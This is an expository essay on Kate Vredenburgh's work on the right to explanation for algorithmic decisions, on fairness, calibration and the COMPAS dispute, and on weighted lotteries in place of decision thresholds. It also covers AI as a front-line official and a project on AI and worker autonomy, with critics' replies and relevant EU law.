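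Vredenburgh's 2021 article contains a good answer to the problem about reasons. She asks for the reasons that count in favour of a rule, and an institution can give those even if its software has none. Taylor considers the idea that a machine might have an institution's reasons "by proxy", but objects that companies often keep those reasons secret. One could reply on Vredenburgh's behalf that a right to explanation would limit this secrecy, so the secrecy can't show that no such right exists. Taylor allows that if a secretive company became more open, people could reasonably ask it for its reasons.

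The problem of finding out what made the difference is harder to answer. Vredenburgh can say that she asks for general rules and for the causes of outcomes such as repayment, which do not require anyone to trace a single decision through the model. But in her 2022 article she notes, following Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, that organisations often use machine learning because they lack good causal knowledge. The lender with the most use for an opaque model may therefore be the least able to tell Ana, the applicant it refused, what causes people to repay. Vredenburgh acknowledged in 2021 that causal explanations require "doing social science", most of which this lender would not yet have done.

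If no person chose loan history as a criterion, the lender may also be able to say little more than that the model used it because it predicted repayment. Even that would help an applicant ask whether loan history was a proxy for wealth.

On the scale of the change, Vredenburgh can again point to similar duties the law already imposes. She also accepts that her argument gives us reason to revisit the intellectual property rules that protect secret systems. So she would probably agree with Taylor that the right is demanding, and disagree only about whether it is too demanding.

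Someone trying to plan would still need explanations, even with information about outcomes. If Ana learns that a bank approves too few poor applicants, she still does not know how to get a loan next year. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect autonomy. Such a focus is better suited to finding discrimination, where Vredenburgh already uses statistical patterns to trigger a demand for explanation.

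### To whom institutions owe explanations

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar calls Vredenburgh's justification excellent and his own argument "orthogonal (and complementary)" to it. He does not attack any of her premises, but he begins with the community in which someone exercises power rather than with the people who face a decision, as she does.

He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. He argues that people who hold power must normally follow proper procedures and have the right to use it, and he grounds that right in authorisation by those subject to the power. Both conditions require publicity, because a community must be able to tell whether they are met.

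Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 1,000 litter constables at random. It notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop, but he cannot prove that he is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable any authority.

On this view, those who hold power owe explanations primarily to the whole political community, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could follow. They need not explain every decision, as long as they can when asked. Sometimes explaining a system to the public's representatives is enough. An army, for example, should explain its use of AI to civilian overseers but need not explain it to the enemy. Lazar uses the same idea to answer the worry that businesses would game search engines if they knew how the engines worked.

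In practice, an institution can satisfy one view without satisfying the other. If a parliamentary committee understood a welfare algorithm perfectly but a claimant had no idea how to correct her debt, that could satisfy Lazar's requirement but not Vredenburgh's. Conversely, every claimant might know a rule that the agency had no authority to adopt. Vredenburgh's right partly overlaps with Lazar's requirement, since it includes having a say in the rules, but a society would have reason to want both.

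Pamuk also wants explanations that help the public judge a whole system. She argues that telling individuals what to change can give the state more power over them. If an algorithm flagged a family as high-risk and the parents were told to give up alcohol or move house, they would have little choice but to try. Vredenburgh also rejects explanations that only identify what change would have produced a different result, but her causal explanations could put similar pressure on people. One could reply on her behalf that she would also give people the reasons for the rules, so they could challenge the rules as well as comply.

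Pamuk also worries that technical transparency gives power to unaccountable experts. She has in mind mainly AI experts from private companies, whereas Vredenburgh's free experts would advise the people affected. Who employs them still matters, because an adviser whom the welfare office can dismiss may be reluctant to criticize it.

### Whether something else would do better

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation* (2025), argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists. They consider three versions of the right and conclude that it is either superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what its defenders want. Their argument mainly challenges Vredenburgh's premise that explanations are necessary.

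One version is a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, such as an office's refusal of a claim. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. Vredenburgh could reply that an interest can be widespread even if people seldom need to act on it. Most people never stand trial, yet everyone has reason to want the right to a defence. And someone in Kyle Behm's position can't know before getting an explanation whether his rejection is one of the rare cases.

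Another version relies on *public reason*, the idea that a government must justify its power in terms that all reasonable citizens can accept. Vredenburgh's 2021 argument does not take this form. She says in a footnote that her normative explanations are less demanding than public justifications, because they need only state the rule and give some reasons for it. Her 2022 article is closer to the public reason version, since it begins with John Rawls's view that a just society needs a public conception of justice.

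The remaining version is a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. This is closest to what Vredenburgh defends, so the claim that something else would work better matters most here. The obvious alternative is an independent audit. She argued in 2021 that evidence of unfairness does little for people who do not know why a feature counts in a decision. Her argument is convincing if individuals must complain for themselves after an audit, but less so if the auditor can order the institution to fix the problem.

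Vredenburgh has a stronger reply, which is that people need explanations in order to plan. An auditor could correct every mistake in Washington's teacher evaluations without telling any teacher how to earn a better rating. The 2022 argument would also help her, because if understanding is valuable for its own sake, no substitute can provide all of that value. But understanding would still have to be valuable enough to justify the burden of providing explanations.

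Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for other decisions in similar areas of policy. Vredenburgh largely avoids this objection because the right she defends also applies to human institutions, but the burden of meeting it grows with the number of institutions it covers.

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Carlo Ludovico Cordasco and Carissa Véliz ask whether the interest in informed self-advocacy can support a general right to explanation by itself. They argue that an explanation serves this interest only if it accurately reflects how the decision was made and can be independently checked. But in some decisions, people have to discover the criteria as they go. A university might recognise the best candidate for a research post by a quality it had not thought to list. If it had to follow criteria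 that an outsider could check, it might choose someone worse. Cordasco and Véliz find a similar trade-off in AI systems and conclude that requiring detailed explanations would systematically make decisions worse.

This objection concerns the burden of explanation, and Vredenburgh already concedes part of it by asking for less detail when an institution distributes benefits such as jobs. She could also question how far the disagreement goes, since Cordasco and Véliz accept that people are sometimes owed detailed explanations for the sake of legality, fairness or trust. Vredenburgh values informed self-advocacy largely because she thinks institutions cannot be fair or legitimate without it.

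Another possible answer is to change what AI does. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that decisions need to be explained, but allows opaque systems to support people making high-risk decisions. It recommends avoiding systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs. A caseworker could treat an algorithm's score as one piece of evidence and then give her own reasons for the decision. This would help Vredenburgh with systems too complex to explain accurately, provided the caseworker makes the decision herself. If she almost always follows the score, her reasons may have little to do with the result.

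### European law in late 2026

European law now includes part of the right that Vredenburgh defends. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Article 15 of the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) gives people access to information about automated decisions, including meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that an organisation must explain in intelligible terms the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough. This comes close to Vredenburgh's demand for the rules. But the GDPR right covers only automated decisions that use personal data, and it does not require the organisation to defend its rules, say what generally causes good outcomes or provide a free expert. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers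 decisions that people make using the output of certain high-risk AI systems. It gives those who suffer significant adverse effects a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the 2024 Act's timetable, it applies from 2 August 2026; the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems concerned a different chapter. Because people can use Article 86 only after a decision, it offers less help with planning than Vredenburgh's right would. It also places no duty on officials who decide without AI, as in Josef K.'s case.

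## Fair cut-offs, AI in public offices and workers' autonomy, 2022 to 2026

In *Fairness* (2024, first published online in 2022), her chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Vredenburgh argues that what we should do about algorithmic bias depends on whether we think of it as a problem of fairness or as some other problem of justice.

### Calibration and justice

A score is *calibrated* if it is equally good evidence about people from every group. Suppose a lender scores applicants by how likely they are to repay. If the score is calibrated, about 70 in 100 people with a score of 70 per cent repay, whichever group they belong to. Vredenburgh finds this standard compelling because it treats like cases alike.

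A calibrated score can still make more mistakes about one group than another. Suppose the lender's model gives everyone a score of either 70 or 20 per cent, and the lender accepts only those with 70. Group A has 200 applicants at 70 per cent and 100 at 20 per cent. In total, 160 of them would repay, and the lender refuses 20 of those 160, or one in eight. Group B has 100 applicants at 70 per cent and 200 at 20 per cent. In total, 110 of them would repay, and the lender refuses 40 of those 110, more than one in three. When two groups repay at different rates, an imperfect calibrated score will almost always have unequal error rates.

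This was the issue in a well-known dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend. Castro recounts in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* that the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that the software's predictions of reoffending came true equally often for both groups.

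Vredenburgh worries that a system may become more accurate by relying on patterns that injustice produced. If past discrimination left a neighbourhood poor, for example, a lender may predict repayment better by using postcodes. Even if its scores were perfectly calibrated, its refusals would help keep the neighbourhood poor. Vredenburgh concludes that when background institutions are unjust, we should put other values of justice ahead of fairness, because fairness has no value without just institutions.

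This last claim seems too strong. If a lender in an unjust society turns down one of two equally poor applicants on a whim, that applicant has a real complaint of unfairness. Vredenburgh could keep her ranking of the values by claiming only that this complaint matters less than the injustice that made both applicants poor.

She ends the chapter with five proposals for governing AI:

- Decide which values are at stake before choosing a remedy for bias.
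- Decouple decision processes, so that, for instance, a low credit score doesn't also cost someone a job.
- Model structural injustice explicitly.
- Improve the quality of the data.
- Use lotteries, which may be weighted, in place of decision thresholds, the cut-off scores that turn a prediction into a yes or a no.

### AI as a front-line official

People also want officials who notice when a rule does not suit their case. In *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice* (2022), Vredenburgh argued that officials should have more "free purposiveness", roughly the freedom to set their own ends, than the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli allows. She thought private actors working for the state should have less. In *AI and bureaucratic discretion* (2023), she asked what happens when AI does some of the officials' work.

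Vredenburgh thinks AI in government often has more in common with a *street-level bureaucrat*, an official who applies policy to particular people, than with a neutral tool or a policymaker. According to her, many writers on the ethics of AI in government treat it as a neutral tool that supplies information, while others compare it to a policymaker with values to promote. A policymaker may decide that benefits should go to those making a genuine effort to find work, but somebody still has to decide whether that includes a father who missed a job interview because his son was ill. A system that sorts claims also settles such questions, even if its designers never thought about them.

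Vredenburgh argues that AI systems in public administration often resemble the indifferent official, a type identified by the political theorist Bernardo Zacka. His *When the State Meets the Street* (2017) describes how front-line workers narrow their role to cope with conflicting demands to be fair, efficient, kind and strict. Some become caregivers and risk burning out. Others become enforcers, who intrude on people's lives in search of cheating. Indifferent officials process cases with little compassion for the people in them. Similarly, if an AI system has nowhere to enter the father's reason for missing his interview, that reason can't affect its decision.

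Indifference has some merits, since an indifferent official does no favours for friends and a claimant may well prefer her to an enforcer. But Vredenburgh also worries that AI could give a whole agency the same disposition. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) explain in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that, on Zacka's view, officials with different dispositions correct and complement each other, and some of them question instructions or blow the whistle. In an office of ten caseworkers, one might think the father deserved his benefit and persuade the others, which couldn't happen if one system replaced all ten.

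The drawback of variety is that the father's benefit may depend on which caseworker he gets. Most people would call that unfair, although Vredenburgh's later work on lotteries suggests that she objects to luck less than they do.

Schmitz and Bryson share her concern about losing variety but dislike comparing AI with an official. They think it may be optimistic to call AI indifferent, since a system may favour the interests of the company that supplies it. They also reject talk of "identically-disposed systems", because an agency does not replace officials with machines one for one. They prefer to treat AI as part of an institution's structure, like its hierarchy and procedures, with no moral status of its own. If nobody can say who is responsible for a decision, they blame whoever designed the system and the institution around it. They would have agencies keep clear lines of human accountability,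 make sure that staff can check that a system works, and keep AI out wherever it makes an agency less legitimate or less stable.

Vredenburgh can accept most of this, because she can compare a system to an official without blaming the system. Her comparison better shows that software makes judgements about individual cases, while Schmitz and Bryson's account is more useful for deciding who should answer for those judgements. Anastasopoulos adds in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* that tools built on statistical regularities can mishandle unusual cases, where an official's discretion matters most.

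### Broome's theory of fairness

Vredenburgh developed the last of her five proposals into a full argument in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* (*Synthese*, 2025). In the abstract of an Oxford talk, *Justification, Decision Thresholds, and Randomness*, she explains how the argument departs from the COMPAS debate. Computer scientists usually say that equal treatment requires the same threshold for everyone and some kind of equality in error rates. Critics mostly dispute the error-rate requirement, whereas Vredenburgh disputes the requirement that everyone face the same threshold.

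A familiar complaint about thresholds is that a lender requiring a credit score of 620 will refuse someone with 619 who may be just as creditworthy as someone with 621. Vredenburgh takes this complaint seriously but argues more broadly that a threshold is unfair unless everyone above it has an equally strong claim and nobody below it has any claim.

Vredenburgh relies on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A claim, in Broome's sense, is a reason to give someone a good because it is owed to *them*. A claim may come from need, a promise or what the person deserves. Running out of onions gives you no claim on your neighbour, but running out of drinking water after a disaster does, if your neighbour has some to spare. Unlike a right, as Vredenburgh uses the term, a claim can be outweighed by other considerations.

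In reply to the objection that no one has a claim to a job or a loan, Vredenburgh argues that an employer who publishes selection criteria commits itself to hiring someone who meets them, which gives qualified applicants a claim. A claim may also be to one of several things. For example, a creditworthy person may have a claim to a loan from some bank, though not from any particular one.

When a good can be divided, Broome's view is easy to apply. If your lunch cost twice as much as your friend's, you pay two thirds of the bill. But nobody can usefully divide a kidney. If two patients have equal claims to one, giving it to neither would satisfy their claims equally, and so would be perfectly fair, but it would waste the kidney. Piller (2017) argues in *Treating Broome Fairly* that cases like this show we sometimes ought to act unfairly. Broome's compromise is a lottery, which gives each person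 a chance of the good in proportion to her claim.

If a college has one place and two applicants with claims of 0.71 and 0.69, a threshold of 0.70 gives the place to the first applicant and leaves the second with no chance. In *Position*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) give a formula for a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance is their claim divided by the sum of everyone's claims. The first applicant's chance is then 0.71 ÷ 1.40, or about 51 per cent, and the second's is 0.69 ÷ 1.40, or about 49 per cent. If a third person with a claim of 0.35 applies, the chances become about 41, 39 and 20 per cent. When there are several places, the college draws one winner, removes that person and recalculates the chances for the rest before drawing again.

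The example assumes that the college knows how strong each claim is. An algorithm usually predicts something else, such as how likely someone is to repay, which may not measure what that person is owed. Vredenburgh leaves open how to measure claims and allows the weights to be imprecise. *Fair by chance*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, proposes using the prediction directly, so that each patient's chance of receiving a scarce therapy matches her algorithmic score. It accepts that the therapy may then go to people who benefit less from it.

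Vredenburgh thinks thresholds can also wrong people above them. If two applicants with claims of 0.95 and 0.71 both get places, the stronger applicant can complain that the procedure did not recognise her stronger claim. Vredenburgh admits that this complaint may seem to be of only philosophical interest, since both applicants got what they wanted. It is hard to feel much sympathy for the stronger applicant, but the argument can rest on the complaint of the person with 0.69, who falls below the threshold.

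A less radical way to introduce chance is to train several models and pick one at random for each decision. If only one of three models would accept an applicant, she has a one-in-three chance of being accepted. Vredenburgh welcomes this approach, but notes that people's chances are unlikely to be in proportion to their claims.

### Are lotteries only for ties?

Most philosophers who write about lotteries think they are fair only for breaking ties, and that a person with a stronger claim should win. Brad Hooker imagines that you need a medicine to save your life and someone else needs it to save a little finger. If a life matters about a thousand times more, a weighted lottery would give the other person a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the medicine, and Hooker sees no reason to take even that risk.

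Vredenburgh has some doubts about the example. One is that a claim to save a finger may not count at all when someone's life is at stake. But she mainly wants us to consider a series of decisions instead of a single one. Suppose a patient has a moderate kidney disease, which makes their life much worse but will not kill them. If kidneys are scarce and every hospital gives priority to the most severe cases, the patient will never get one, however long they wait, because it was, in Broome's phrase, "never on the cards".

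Algorithms make this situation more common because many institutions now use the same model, or different models that give similar results, which is called *algorithmic monoculture*. According to a figure Jain and colleagues cite, more than 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring-software vendor, HireVue. If ten employers use one model with one threshold, all ten will reject an applicant who scores just below it. If each employer instead ran its own lottery and gave her a 10 per cent chance, she would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The lotteries would not create more jobs, but they would make it less likely that the same applicants are rejected everywhere.

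A defender of thresholds could reply that losing every time is not unjust if someone else always has a stronger claim. Vredenburgh answers that the rules which determine the strength of claims are partly arbitrary. A society could choose among several equally just ways of organising its economy. Even with a settled history and culture, it could use different but equally good rules, for example by classifying kidney disease differently. Front-line officials also have several acceptable ways of applying the rules they are given. Someone who always loses under the current rules might therefore have had one of the strongest claims under equally good ones.

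Even if the rules are arbitrary, Vredenburgh argues against giving everyone an equal chance, because people plan their lives around public rules and institutions in effect promise to honour the claims those rules create. A student who spent years meeting a university's requirements could reasonably object if the university gave her the same chance as someone who barely met them. Vredenburgh uses contractualism here, as she did in arguing for a right to explanation, and looks for the procedure that leaves nobody with too strong a complaint. A weighted lottery gives people with weaker claims some chance while still favouring those with stronger ones.

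The argument is most convincing when claims are close, as with 0.71 and 0.69, and less so when they are far apart and the stakes are high. If a severely ill patient has twice the claim of a moderately ill one, a weighted lottery cuts her chance of a kidney from certainty to two in three. She may die as a result. The other patient would have no chance of a kidney without the lottery but will live either way, so her complaint seems much weightier. Vredenburgh can allow for this because she says fairness is only one reason among others and the overall good can outweigh it. Her argument therefore gives institutions a reason to be wary of thresholds, but not always a sufficient reason to abandon them.

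Large numbers of weak claims cause another problem. Suppose ten trained violinists, each with a claim of 0.9, apply for one seat in an orchestra. Ten thousand people who have never touched a violin also apply, each with a claim of 0.01 because the job would fulfil a lifelong dream. The violinists' claims add up to 9 and the others' to 100, so there is about a 92 per cent chance that the seat will go to someone who cannot play. Vredenburgh answers that equality does not require giving everyone a chance at every good, since people can pursue their life plans without this job. She also says that an institution may exclude very small claims for the sake of the overall good. This is sensible, but it brings back a threshold, though a lower one. She adds that it is sometimes unfair to give people with small claims no chance.

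Vredenburgh also considers whether a weighted lottery needs thresholds of its own, to sort people into groups with stronger and weaker claims. She answers that institutional rules often create sharp categories already. She could also point out that a scoring mistake matters less in a lottery. If the college wrongly scored the first applicant at 0.69, her chance of a place would fall from about 51 to 50 per cent, whereas with the threshold she would lose the place.

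Her argument fits less easily with her earlier chapter. In *Synthese* she assumes that the institutions use morally permissible rules, which is partly why the claims those rules create deserve respect. But in the chapter she wrote that fairness has no value where background institutions are unjust. If that is right, it is unclear how much a lottery's fairness matters in an unjust society. A lottery could still do some good there by giving disadvantaged people chances they now lack, but that would be a reason based on justice and would not depend on Broome's account of fairness.

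### Are lotteries better than other arbitrary choices?

The philosopher Tim Henning argues that lotteries are not special. If two people have equal claims, what matters is that the decision-maker has no improper reason for favouring one of them. In some contexts, choosing the person whose name comes first alphabetically would do just as well as a lottery. Henning also thinks a chance is worth having only because it may get you the good, so giving the losers a chance does not give them a separate benefit.

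Vredenburgh is willing to grant all this for equal claims. But when claims differ, people's chances should differ in the same proportion, and choosing by name would achieve that only by an extraordinary coincidence. She gives the same answer to those who say that a natural lottery has already taken place. Suppose a rescuer can save either three people on one island or seven on another. Perhaps each person was equally likely to end up on either island, so that a further draw would count chance twice. But if some had stronger claims to rescue, the currents would not have given them a correspondingly better chance of reaching the island that is rescued.

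This answer is sound if chances should be proportional to claims. Someone who thinks lotteries should only break ties has no reason to accept it, so the answer depends on Vredenburgh's reply to that objection.

She also says that people need a *real* chance, and that it isn't enough for the outcome to be unknown. Castro's article suggests a difficulty, because once someone's data is in a typical computer system, the result is already fixed, and if determinism is true, so is the result of every lottery. Castro thinks a lottery can still be fair as long as nobody loses for an irrelevant reason, such as not knowing anyone at the hospital. Vredenburgh could adopt this test, but she would then need another way to explain what it means to have had a real chance of winning.

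### Your Boss is a Machine

Vredenburgh's current project returns to the workplace. Her earlier paper "Freedom at Work" argued that opaque systems can alienate people from their jobs. In LSE's *Dr Kate Vredenburgh awarded a UKRI Future Leaders Fellowship*, she said she would use the fellowship "to begin a new project about AI and the future of work". The project runs from September 2024 to August 2028. Its main questions, according to LSE's *Your Boss is a Machine*, are what worker autonomy is, why it is morally valuable, and how AI can hinder or promote it.

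According to the project description, increasingly general AI could replace some of a worker's tasks, amplify her skills so that she works better, or cause *deskilling*. Deskilling may be economic. For example, a junior lawyer who lets a chatbot draft every contract may never learn to draft one, and so become less valuable to employers. It may also be moral. A caseworker who always follows a system's recommendation may lose the ability to tell when someone deserves an exception. The description says that replacing tasks and amplifying skills improve workers' wellbeing, while deskilling seriously threatens their autonomy, especially early in their careers.

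The optimism about replacing tasks needs some qualification. A nurse may be glad to lose her paperwork, but not the time she spends talking to patients. Replacement can also lead to deskilling. Junior lawyers, for example, learn to write difficult contracts by drafting simple ones.

The project combines philosophy, social science and law. Vredenburgh plans to develop a new moral theory of worker autonomy, grounded in new research on how AI affects workers in the UK. She wants to use the theory to develop measures of autonomy and assess proposals for regulation. She is starting with theory because existing accounts of autonomy, and the instruments social scientists use to measure it, date from before AI. For example, a questionnaire that asks people whether they choose how to do their work could easily miss deskilling. The junior lawyer may correctly report being free to rewrite anything the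 chatbot drafts, but not know enough to improve it.
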